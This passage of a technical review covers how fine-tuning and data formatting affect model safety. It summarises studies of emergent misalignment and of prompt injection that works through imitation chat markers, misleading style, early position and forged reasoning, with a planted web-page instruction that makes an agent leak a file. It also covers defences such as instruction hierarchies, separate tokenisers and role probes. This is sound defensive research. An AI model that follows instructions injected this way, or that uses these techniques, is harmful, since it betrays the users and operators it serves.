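In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to answers to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% to 90% for the other models. The effect was less specific for "money", where the answer rate fell from 60% to 36% when refusals were tied to that word, but also to 42% when they were tied to any of the other words.

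### Recasting harmful content as advice or code

Changing the form of the training content can have a larger effect than changing the template, which leaves the request and answer as they were. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment by recasting the same harmful training content in different forms.

In one example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and supplements affect blood donation, and the assistant gives false advice. In the code version, the user asks for a function with fields for the routine, the supplement and the number of weeks since starting. The researchers also recast unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as programming advice. Recasting reduced broad misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

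The paper is unclear about whether turning the insecure code into advice increased misalignment. According to the introduction, advice caused more misalignment than code, which suggests that it did. But according to a figure caption, misalignment fell both when code was turned into advice and when advice was turned into code.

Recasting probably matters more than changing the template because it changes the assistant's task from advising a person to completing a function. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad answers in every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread less readily between tasks than between subjects, and it was usually strongest when the test task matched the training task. However, it spread strongly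 between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

Li, Dai and colleagues offer a more general explanation. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured its distance from the training data in the original model's internal states. If $h(x)$ is the model's state for prompt $x$ and $\mu$ is the average state for the training prompts, the distance is

$$1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu\big)$$

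Prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and chose the best-performing layer, so distance probably predicts the result for a single prompt less well.

The rival account is that narrow harmful training moves a model towards a generally bad character, or persona. Li, Dai and colleagues describe earlier evidence for this account. Some researchers found "misaligned persona features" inside models that can steer this behaviour, and others found that models trained on different harmful data shared much the same internal direction of misalignment.

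Li, Dai and colleagues confirm that the directions are similar for datasets in similar formats. The cosine similarity was 0.80 between the directions for bad medical advice and the aesthetic preferences, 0.46 between those for the medical advice and its code version, and −0.12 between those for the medical advice and the code version of the aesthetic preferences. In a model trained on the medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found with insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

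They also compared trained models with models that had only been prompted to act evil. Distance predicted harmful answers in the trained models (average correlation −0.75) but not, on average, in the prompted ones (−0.08). The correlations for the prompted models ranged widely, from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo, the correlation was almost the same for the prompted model (−0.66) and the trained one (−0.65).

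These results are consistent with a weaker version of the persona account, in which training shifts the model's character, most strongly in contexts that resemble the training data. They are evidence against a stronger version, in which a single evil character takes over in every context.

Recasting harmful data as code is not a reliable safeguard. About half of the misalignment remained on average, and the test used only open-ended chat questions. If misalignment is strongest near the training format, a model trained on the code version may behave worse when writing code than this test suggests.

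### When to match the deployed format

A model trained in the deployed format usually performs the new skill best in that format, but any loss of refusal will also be greatest there. Whether the training format should match the deployed one therefore depends on what the examples teach.

For a harmless task with few or no refusals in the data, the safety prompt is best left out of training and used in deployment. The chat markers should normally be the same in training and deployment. When Lyu and colleagues trained without markers and tested with markers and the safety prompt, harmful compliance was below 0.5%, but maths accuracy was about 24%, compared with 30% when the markers matched. Leaving the safety prompt out of training also means relying on the operator to always add it in deployment. Without it, the model trained on plain chat complied with 11% of harmful requests.

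Matching makes more sense when the training is meant to teach the model to follow system prompts. Those examples need system prompts, and the prompts should vary in ways that change the correct answer. If every example has the same prompt, the model can predict the answers equally well without using it, so training does little to teach it to follow a different one. This advice is based on reasoning about how training works rather than on a direct comparison.

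Safety training is harder for an openly released model because users may run it with no system prompt. Latif and colleagues trained with a safety prompt and tested without one, the reverse of what Lyu and colleagues recommend. Their method rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Without the prompt, the model might never produce a safe answer to some difficult requests, leaving none to reward. In a case study on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, the method reduced unsafe output and mostly preserved maths ability. The case study evaluated the method as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the safety prompt contributed.

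The two recommendations are compatible because the training data have opposite effects on safety. Lyu and colleagues wanted to keep the side effects of maths training out of conversations that use the safety prompt, while Latif and colleagues wanted refusals learned with the prompt to carry over to conversations without it. Those refusals may not carry over well. Inoculation prompting relies on bad behaviour fading once the training prompt is removed, and good behaviour might fade in the same way. A developer who trains with a safety prompt but can't guarantee its use should therefore judge the model by how it behaves without the prompt.

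## Marking who is speaking, and which instruction wins

A model can follow its system prompt reliably only if it can distinguish that prompt from a user's message or a web page. Chat templates mark the speaker of every message. These markers are enough in principle, but models also infer the speaker from writing style, layout and position, because all these cues agree in ordinary training data. When the cues conflict, a model can give web page text more authority than the text's role allows.

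### The intended order

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source:

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the document, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the document or system messages |
| Developer | Customers who build applications on the models |
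| User | People who use those applications |
| Guideline | Defaults in the document, which context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool output, the assistant's own messages, and quoted or untrusted text |

If two instructions conflict, the one from the higher level wins. If both come from the same level, the later one replaces the earlier one. Suppose a developer tells an assistant to reply only in French, the user asks for English, and a web page contains an instruction to recommend a product. The assistant should reply in French and treat the instruction on the page as information. If the user had asked it to follow the steps on that page, those steps would have had authority, because a higher level can delegate authority.

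Many open models have no developer role, so an application's standing instructions go in the system message. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes to the document in August 2026, and none concerns this order.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. To measure compliance, OpenAI uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses, including the one on conflicting instructions. Two or three conversations per clause are enough to find gross failures, but not to show which cues a model relies on.

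### Training a model to follow the order

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for ranking instructions by source, tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and then tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. Otherwise, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if ignoring it leaves no way to proceed.

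To teach the first behaviour, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer the whole request. To teach the second, they added a conflicting instruction at a lower level and trained the model to answer as it would have without that instruction. They treated every instruction in a web page or other tool output as one to ignore.

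The training improved resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, it also made the model sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests.

These gains don't prove that the model learned to track who was speaking. Hostile instructions in such data always come from low-ranking sources, so a model can also succeed by recognising hostile wording. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on similar data. In their test prompts, the system message restricted what the model could discuss, and the user asked for something forbidden. They added a sentence lifting the restriction, either to the user's message, where it has no authority, or to the system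 message, where it does.

| Model | Refusals, sentence in user message | Refusals, sentence in system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The training made the model less sensitive to the source of the sentence. A general increase in refusals could explain part of the change, and the test had only 50 prompts with ten answers each. The result still shows that a model can score almost perfectly on a standard injection test without using roles.

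*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a method for five levels of instruction priority and reports that earlier published methods stopped at three or four.

### Why the markers should be enough

The chat template starts each message with a reserved token, followed by a role label such as "user" or "tool". If a web page contains the same characters as a reserved token, the software should encode them as several ordinary tokens. A model can therefore identify who wrote a passage from the role label after the last reserved start token before it.

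Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can do this computation, so a lack of capacity can't explain why much larger models fail at it.

### What role probes measure

Ye and colleagues built probes to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text internally. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped every passage in the markers of five roles: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. For each layer of the model, they trained a simple classifier to predict the role $r$ from the model's internal state $h_t$ at token $t$:

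$$P(r \mid h_t)$$

The text was identical across roles, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, processed by the open model gpt-oss-20b. These are the scores for the parts written in the style of the model's private reasoning:

| Markers around the text | Average probability of "private reasoning" |
|---|---|
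| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| User markers around the whole conversation | 85% |

In the last case, the probability of "user" was only 2%, although everything was inside user markers.

A test with 200 real conversations and four models gave a similar result. The researchers wrapped each whole conversation in tool markers and measured how the probes classified the text users had written.

| Model | "User", correct markers | "User", tool markers | "Tool", tool markers |
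|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The probes' scores also predict behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file through instructions hidden in a web page, the success rate was 2% where the instructions had the lowest "user" scores and 70% where they had the highest. The relationship held after controlling for the role claimed in the surrounding text. This evidence matters because the scores alone don't establish what drives behaviour. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and these probes had never seen conversational text in training.

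In another experiment, which didn't depend on probes, Ye and colleagues added false reasoning to harmful requests and wrote it to resemble the model's own. Across several models, 61% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 10% when another model rewrote the reasoning to remove that style but keep the argument.

### Models mix style and structure

Ye and colleagues conclude that style influences models more than markers do. Edelman and colleagues found more mixed results when they asked models whether a particular snippet in a conversation came from a tool. In one version of the test, the text's style was misleading but there were no false markers. In the other, the text was random web material, so its style didn't indicate its source, but it contained imitation markers made of ordinary tokens.

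Gemini 3.6 Flash made almost no mistakes with misleading style but failed on imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading style than with imitation markers. The paper cautions that a model may rely on different cues in different settings.

An attack that imitates both style and structure works on models that rely on either. In Edelman and colleagues' injection tests, GPT-5.4 carried out tasks hidden in tool output 47.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when a genuine user asked. The ratio of the two rates is 96%, and a ratio near 100% means that the model followed hidden requests about as often as genuine ones. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the ratio ranged from 63% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 104% for Claude Opus 5. The 104% figure is within the margin of error of 100%.

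The test somewhat favoured the attacker because it left special characters in the tool output unchanged. With the benchmark's usual formatting, GPT-5.4's ratio was 87%.

### Why agreeing cues leave the right rule unlearned

The proof by Edelman and colleagues also shows how training can fail to teach the right rule. Their small transformer gives each token a content score,

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{D_u(x)}{D_t(x)}$$

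where $D_u(x)$ and $D_t(x)$ are the token's frequencies in user and tool messages. Let $C$ be the average content score of the passage, and let $R$ be 1 if the label the model reads is "user" and −1 if it is "tool". In simplified form, the decision is

$$z = (1-w)\,C + w\,R$$

and the model treats the passage as user text when $z$ is positive. Suppose a tool message consists of words that are four times as common in user messages. Then $C = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and $R = -1$. With equal weights, $z \approx 0.19$, so style wins and the answer is wrong. The label wins only if $w$ is above about 0.58.

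A second number, $\eta$, determines whether imitation markers count when the model looks for the label. The attention to a label depends partly on

$$s_{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_{\text{imitation}}$$

where each $s$ indicates whether that kind of marker comes just before the label. At $\eta = 1$ the two kinds count equally, and at $\eta = 0$ only real markers count. These settings give three rules:

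| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading style | Imitation markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by style | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Read the latest label after any marker | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Read the latest label after a real marker | Right | Right | Right | Right |

All three rules succeed on ordinary conversations. If the training data contain no imitation markers, $s_{\text{imitation}}$ is always zero, and changing $\eta$ does not affect the output or the loss. Training on such data, however much there is, therefore does not push the model towards the third rule rather than the second.

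To see which rules a model learns, Edelman and colleagues trained another two-layer transformer in three stages:

1. In pretraining, 90% of conversations had no markers at all, and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. In instruction tuning, all conversations had reserved markers, and the style of each message matched its role.
3. In robustness training, some messages had the style of the wrong role, and the model learned to respond according to the true one.

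After the second stage, the model behaved as if it judged by style. It handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly and resisted imitation markers, but failed when the style was misleading. After the third stage, it handled misleading style well but failed on imitation markers. An attack that combined misleading style with imitation markers remained effective throughout. The model's attention shifted accordingly from nearby content to role labels, but it did not distinguish real markers from imitations.

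Pretraining may have contributed, since ordinary-text markers were useful there and later stages didn't penalise relying on them. The proof doesn't show that training must produce these rules, and a toy model with random tokens is far simpler than a real one.

However, a test on Qwen3.5-27B gave a similar result. Before further training, the model failed on both misleading style and imitation markers. Fine-tuning against one problem worked very well on new examples of the same kind but hardly helped with the other. Training on imitation markers gave no protection against misleading style, while training on misleading style raised accuracy on a few kinds of imitation marker, to 36.2% at best, and did not help with imitations of Qwen's own format.

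### Closeness to the start of the text

Position is another cue that usually matches the role, because system prompts come first. Wang and colleagues studied this cue by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples with 50 different system instructions. Each user message could be read either as data or as a request. For example, if the system prompt asks the model to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", the right answer is "Hypothetical".

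The first shortcut was the type of task. The model treated familiar tasks as instructions wherever they appeared, and swapping the system and user messages barely changed its outputs. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance from 33% to 96% on one set of prompt-extraction attacks, and from 33% to 72% on a set of hijacking attacks.

The improved model turned out to rely on how close an instruction was to the start of the text. In one test, the system prompt included an instruction to say whether the user's message contained a password, and the user's message was written to make the model say something else. The model was right every time when the instruction came first in the system prompt, but accuracy fell below 50% when a few general sentences came before it. Putting such sentences after the instruction reduced accuracy much less.

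The meaning of the general sentences might have distracted the model, so Wang and colleagues also tried inserting blank tokens, and then changing only the position numbers. In both cases, the model gradually stopped treating the system prompt as an instruction as the prompt's distance from the start grew.

Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with their probes in gpt-oss-20b. They removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly marked system prompt at token 100. Unmarked text at the very beginning scored close to 100% as system text, while the real system prompt scored about 5%. Even when the system prompt was in its normal place at the start, its score fell quickly from one token to the next. This may help explain the earlier finding that long system prompts lose priority.

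The ratio of "system" to "user" scores helped predict which instruction the model would follow. In 160 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, it gave an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone. This model normally runs with a fixed opening system prompt, so other models may rely less on position.

### Could packing change the position shortcut?

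Suppose a training sequence holds three conversations of 1,000 tokens each. The system prompts all begin at position 0 if numbering restarts with each conversation, and at positions 0, 1,000 and 2,000 if it continues. Continuous numbering may seem to stop a model from learning that early text has authority.

With a document mask and rotary position encoding, however, the two arrangements are equivalent, as they are for packed documents. The first token of each conversation remains the earliest one visible, so the model can still use the shortcut.

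Without a mask, the third system prompt is 2,000 tokens from the earliest visible token. The model can then no longer identify system text by its closeness to that token, so it might use the role markers instead. A start token before each conversation would partly restore the shortcut, since the model could measure distance from the nearest one. In a related change, Wang and colleagues reduced the position shortcut by inserting text before the key instruction in training examples.

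But the model would also see two earlier system prompts that no longer apply. It might learn that system text loses its authority when newer text arrives, which would be harmful in a long conversation. The net effect on instruction priority is conjecture and could go in either direction. Leaving out the mask also has other disadvantages, so it would be better to vary where the key instruction appears within real system prompts.

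### Reserved delimiters and varied training data

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) marked the boundary between instructions and data with reserved tokens, filtered imitations of those tokens out of the data, and fine-tuned models to ignore instructions in the data. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added an instruction from another example to the data section, if there was one. About half of these additions also imitated the format of a new exchange.

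On Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, the method cut the success rate of manually written attacks from up to 96% to at most 2%. It was much less effective against attacks optimised by computer. The strongest kind still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%, and 56% on Mistral, down from 99%.

Answer quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers to those of an older model, rose from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and fell from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral. The main practical drawback is that an application has to supply instructions and data separately. That suits a program that summarises documents but not an open-ended chatbot, where users mix the two.

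To see which kinds of training data mattered, Chen and colleagues trained Llama without the reserved tokens or the filter:

| Text added to the data in training | Answer quality | Success of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 41% |
| Instructions | 66.0% | 16% |
| Imitated exchanges | 66.1% | 3% |
| Both | 66.0% | 0% |
| False markers, with a refusal as the answer | 60.3% | 70% |

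(This comparison left out the optimised attacks.)

The last row shows that the target answer matters as well as the added text. Teaching the model to reject false markers made it refuse some legitimate requests and left it more vulnerable than it was with no special training.

With the varied data and the filter in place, the type of delimiter made no measurable difference to security. The strongest attack that imitated the delimiters succeeded 1% of the time whether they were ordinary text, reserved tokens or a mixture. Using only reserved tokens gave the best answer quality, at 67.6%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary text and 60.2% to 64.0% for mixtures. This is direct evidence about role marking, but reserved tokens could have improved security only slightly when the attack success rate was 1%.

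These results fit the findings of Edelman and colleagues, because the true role conflicted with both content and format in the combined data. They trained Qwen against each kind of misleading cue separately, never against both together, so it is unknown whether combined training would have worked as well in their experiments.

Ye and colleagues point out that relying on examples of attacks can teach a model to distrust a request, such as one to upload files, even when it comes from the user. Training data should therefore include the same request from both a legitimate and an illegitimate source, with a different answer for each.

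### Position gaps and role embeddings

Another approach is to give every token a sign of its role that the text itself can't change. Wang and colleagues did this with position numbers. If the last system token is at position $k$, the first user token gets position

$$k + 1 + d$$

instead of $k+1$. They used a gap $d$ of 256 or 512 and kept the order within each message. The table shows how often models resisted attacks after training on the original data, without the swapped examples.

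| Attack set | Llama 3 8B, ordinary | Llama 3 8B, gap | Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | Gemma 2 9B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most where ordinary training had done badly. Training the embeddings of the existing role markers changed these results by at most 5 points. For Llama, the swapped examples gave larger gains than the gap on both TensorTrust sets, but the gap reduced the position shortcut that remained after training on those examples. The gap lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks only from 98% to 96% or 97%.

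This is direct evidence that position numbering in fine-tuning can affect which instructions a model prioritises. It comes from two models released in 2024 and conversations with only a system prompt and one user message, so it doesn't show where to place gaps in the numbering in a long conversation with tool use.

Role embeddings work in a similar way. The software adds a vector for the role, $u_{\text{role}}$, to the usual vector for the token, $e_{\text{token}}$:

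$$x = e_{\text{token}} + u_{\text{role}}$$

The text of a web page can't change $u_{\text{role}}$. Edelman and colleagues note that studies of role embeddings report better resistance to injection but haven't tested imitation markers. The model still has to learn to use the vector, and if style and role always agree in training, the embedding could become a redundant cue.

### Separating markers from text in the tokeniser

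All of this assumes that a web page can't produce real reserved tokens, which is often false for open models. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, examined 256 chat tokenisers from the most downloaded models on a public hub. By default, all of them converted marker text into the reserved token, even inside a user's message. A setting that developers often recommend as a fix left 56.6% exposed, mainly because it misses many markers for tools and reasoning.

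Their remedy processes message content with a separate tokeniser that cannot produce reserved tokens, and lets the template insert those tokens directly. It needs no training and leaves the content intact. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% before. Deleting marker text from messages also preserved ordinary accuracy, but it damaged content that legitimately contains markers, such as technical documentation. On tasks involving such content, models scored 59.9% with the separate tokeniser, 8.5% with standard tokenisation and 2.2% with deletion.

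The effect on attacks was mixed. These are average success rates for the same hidden instruction on five models (two for the tool row), when the system prompt contained only the task:

| What the inserted text imitated | Standard | Marker text deleted | Separate tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Markers, inexactly | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| A user message | 99.9% | 74.6% | 92.8% |
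| A system message | 46.9% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| A tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 7.4% |

Text that imitated a user message without the reserved tokens still worked 92.8% of the time, consistent with the evidence that models respond to imitation markers. Imitated system messages even became more effective, perhaps because the instruction now stayed inside the user's message instead of looking like background.

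The separate tokeniser had a larger effect when the system prompt also told the model to treat the user's message as data. With standard tokenisation, imitated user messages succeeded 98.3% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 99.0% on Ministral 3 8B. The separate tokeniser lowered these rates to 50.0% and 23.3%. On Qwen3.8-27B, it lowered the success rate of imitated tool results from 53.4% to 0.7%.

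Yang and colleagues also tested released models trained to separate instructions from data through their embeddings. This training gave much stronger protection, and adding the separate tokeniser didn't improve it further. But the training also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 points. For most developers, the tokeniser change is the sensible first step because it has almost no downside, but it can't replace training on examples in which the cues conflict.

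### Detecting a mistaken role

The software always has the true role of each message, so it can compare this with the role the model assigns internally. Edelman and colleagues trained probes for this comparison on artificial conversations made of random tokens. Each conversation contained several messages in sequence, whereas Ye and colleagues had trained their probes on single messages. The multi-message probes separated clean conversations from successful role imitations almost perfectly, even at false-alarm rates below 1%, and outperformed probes trained on realistic attacks.

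Asking the model who wrote each passage was also accurate at first, but it required much more computation, and an attacker who expected the question could make the model answer wrongly. Probes have avoided both problems in tests so far and don't require retraining the model. But they can't detect a hidden instruction if the model correctly recognises it as tool output and follows it anyway.

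## Checking a pipeline and testing whether a choice matters

A team can find most preprocessing errors without training a model, by examining the token sequences its pipeline produces. Showing that a correctly implemented choice changes behaviour is much harder. It takes several training runs per condition, because runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes example order and other random choices) can differ noticeably in safety.

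### Reading the sequences and counting what is missing

A pipeline check should start by decoding finished training sequences back to text, with special tokens visible and the tokens in the loss highlighted. The sequences should come from the last step before the model, because conversations that have only been formatted don't yet show the effects of packing and truncation. Signs of failure include two start tokens in a row, an unintended default system prompt, an end token left out of the loss, and a sequence that starts in the middle of an answer.

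Checking fifty random sequences is enough to reveal an error that affects every example, but it has a 61% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of them ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). A script should therefore also compare every conversation before and after processing and count those that lost their system prompt, a warning label, the final end mark or all their trainable tokens.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, published some of these counts for a fine-tuning set of 866,138 examples. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the software truncated 4.94% of them, about 43,000, and dropped 1.42% because they had no trainable tokens left. With the same recipe and a limit of 4,096 tokens, it truncated 1.97% and dropped 0.50%.

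A low overall loss rate can hide a large loss in one type of example. If 1,200 of 100,000 conversations lose their last answer, the overall rate is 1.2%. But if all 1,200 are among the 2,000 conversations that end in a refusal, training loses 60% of those examples of refusing late in a conversation. Losses should therefore be counted separately for each type of example, and a rate several times the average for any type is a warning sign.

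### Testing for leaks between packed conversations

If the pipeline uses a document mask, changing one conversation should not affect the model's outputs for its neighbour. The test has four steps:

1. Pack conversation A before conversation B, with the document mask on and dropout (random switching-off of parts of the model) disabled.
2. Record the model's output scores at every position in B.
3. Replace the words in A, keeping the number of tokens the same so that B doesn't move.
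4. Run the model again and compare the scores in B.

If B changes by more than rounding error, the mask has failed. The test has to use the real training software because some masks fail only with particular attention code. According to IBM Research's *Improving Hugging Face training efficiency through packing with flash attention*, earlier packing code ignored example boundaries when it ran with Flash Attention 2, a popular fast implementation of attention, so examples attended to each other and quality fell.

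Both runs should be packed. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Different output when we inference through packing with flash attention in bf16* explains that packed and padded versions of the same text go through different low-level computations, so their outputs can differ slightly even without a bug. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), which audits models for a closely related fault, offers a way to distinguish leaks from rounding error by making progressively larger changes to the hidden text. The effect of a leak grows with the size of the change, while rounding error stays flat.

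The test also needs a positive control. If a developer turns the mask off on purpose and the test still passes, the test is broken. *The Mask Is Not the Model* inserted 192 faults into eight public models, and its test located every one in the right layer. Inspecting the attention mask found none of them, and some of the models had no attention mask.

A pipeline can pass this check and still have the wrong prediction targets at document boundaries. In the pretraining software that NVIDIA's *Packed Sequences* describes, a separate setting controls those targets, so a developer has to check them in the decoded text.

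### Measuring each behaviour's share of the loss

To see how much each behaviour counts in training, a developer can label conversations by type, such as refusal, persona or maths, and run a few hundred batches without updating the model. The share of type $k$ is

$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{t \in k} w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_{t} w_t\,\ell_t}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $w_t$ is the weight that the software actually gives it. The weight is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to $\ell_t$, so the developer can measure it instead of trusting the documentation. Setting every $\ell_t$ to 1 gives the share of the weight alone.

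The calculation should cover the same conversations with packing on and off. A large difference means packing has changed the averaging rule, as in the earlier example where refusals' share of the weight fell from 40% to about 3%. Such a change is a failure if it was unplanned, though a low share is not a failure in itself.

### Comparing training with deployment

The last check before training compares the exact token IDs that the deployed software sends to the model with those that the training pipeline produces for the same conversation. Comparing decoded text isn't enough, because a reserved marker and an imitation made of ordinary tokens can look identical. The test conversations should include one with no system prompt, one with an empty system prompt, one with reasoning in earlier turns, one with a tool result, and one where the user's message contains marker text. Some differences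 may be deliberate, such as a safety prompt that appears only in deployment, but any unintended difference means the check has failed.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes how such a mismatch spoiled an evaluation. The researchers had fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, but a default in the chat template turned reasoning off. The evaluation ran for four hours on four processors and produced the wrong kind of answers, with no error or warning. They noticed because they had rerun a model whose result they already knew, and the share of its replies lacking the requested answer line had fallen from 24% to 1.1%.

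### Why pack length is hard to test by itself

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* advises researchers to change one variable at a time, which can be difficult. In its example, two datasets differ in size but the batch size and number of passes are the same, so the model trained on the larger dataset takes more optimiser steps (updates to the model). An experiment on preprocessing should therefore keep the documents, their order, the number of tokens and the number of optimiser steps the same as far as possible.

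Changing the pack length changes several things at once. NVIDIA recommends comparing lengths at the same number of token positions per step, such as 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, 16 of 4,096 or 8 of 8,192, which all total 65,536. Even then, the three models train on different text, with different text around it in the same sequence. A conversation of 3,000 tokens has to be cut or split at 2,048, but it fits at 4,096 with 1,096 positions left for other text, and at 8,192 with 5,192 left.

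Changing the hardware can alter which conversations share a pack, because the software may pad each conversation to a multiple of a number that depends on how the processors divide the work. Logged token counts can also be misleading, since in NVIDIA's software they can measure the capacity of the sequences rather than the useful text in them.

To test the effect of pack length alone, a team could remove every conversation longer than the shortest pack length being tested, use a document mask, and average the loss over all answer tokens in the batch. If each training step also contains the same conversations in every run, pack length should make almost no difference, and a large difference would suggest a bug.

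### A factorial test of masking and truncation

A factorial experiment tries every combination of two or more choices. Here the choices are whether to use a document mask and whether truncation removes the system prompt.

The earlier 5,100-token conversation, with a 600-token system prompt and ten 450-token messages, shows how to keep everything else equal. One version keeps the last 4,096 tokens, which drops the system prompt. The other keeps the system prompt and the last 3,496 tokens. Both are 4,096 tokens long, so every conversation can have the same place and neighbours in all four conditions. The last four answers are complete in both versions, and the training loss should be computed only on those. Position numbers should continue across the whole pack in every condition, so that turning the mask on or off changes nothing else.

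The four conditions then have the same order, number of steps and target tokens. Apart from the system prompt, the only difference is that the version without it keeps more of the early conversation.

Testing the two choices together matters because, without a mask, a conversation that has lost its own system prompt can attend to a neighbour's. Suppose the finished models broke their system prompts at these invented rates:

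| | System prompt kept in training | System prompt lost in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Document mask** | 5% | 8% |
| **No mask** | 6% | 14% |

Losing the prompt adds 3 percentage points with a mask and 8 without one. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 5 points. Testing each choice separately, with the other at its safer setting, would show increases of 3 points and 1 point. Adding these increases to the baseline would give 9% for the worst combination, rather than 14%.

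Each behaviour needs its own measure and a comparison that rules out an easy explanation:

| Outcome | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt adherence | One request under several system prompts, some of which conflict with it | Requests that agree with the system prompt |
| Persona stability | Ratings of an assigned persona at turns 1, 10 and 50 | The same model without a persona |
| Instruction priority | A task hidden in tool output | The same task from a genuine user |
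| Refusal | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
| General ability | Knowledge, maths and instructions that a program can check | The model before fine-tuning |

A combined safety score would hide important differences between kinds of misbehaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, with about 400 test items for each. They also ran a popular eight-question test that gives a single misalignment rate. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change from fine-tuning and 1 is the worst possible result. They treat a rise in misalignment as suspect if general ability also falls by more than 5 percentage points, since a less capable model can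 give bad answers without any change in disposition.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of safety benchmark and judge. Results are therefore more convincing if they hold for two judges.

Testing three effects (the mask, truncation and their interaction) on five outcomes makes 15 comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. The team should therefore name one main outcome in advance, and system-prompt adherence is the natural choice.

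### How many prompts to use

Suppose a team wants to tell a violation rate of 5% from one of 10%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With $p_1 = 0.05$, $p_2 = 0.10$ and their average $\bar p = 0.075$, the number of prompts per condition is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx \frac{(0.730+0.312)^2}{0.0025} \approx 435$$

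AdvBench's 520 requests are enough to meet this standard, but StrongREJECT's 313 are too few. Detecting smaller differences takes far more prompts, such as about 1,470 to distinguish 5% from 7.5%.

These have to be different prompts. Several replies to one prompt tend to be similar, so Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, treats the prompt rather than the reply as the unit of analysis. If a team samples $m$ replies to each of $N$ prompts and the replies to a prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

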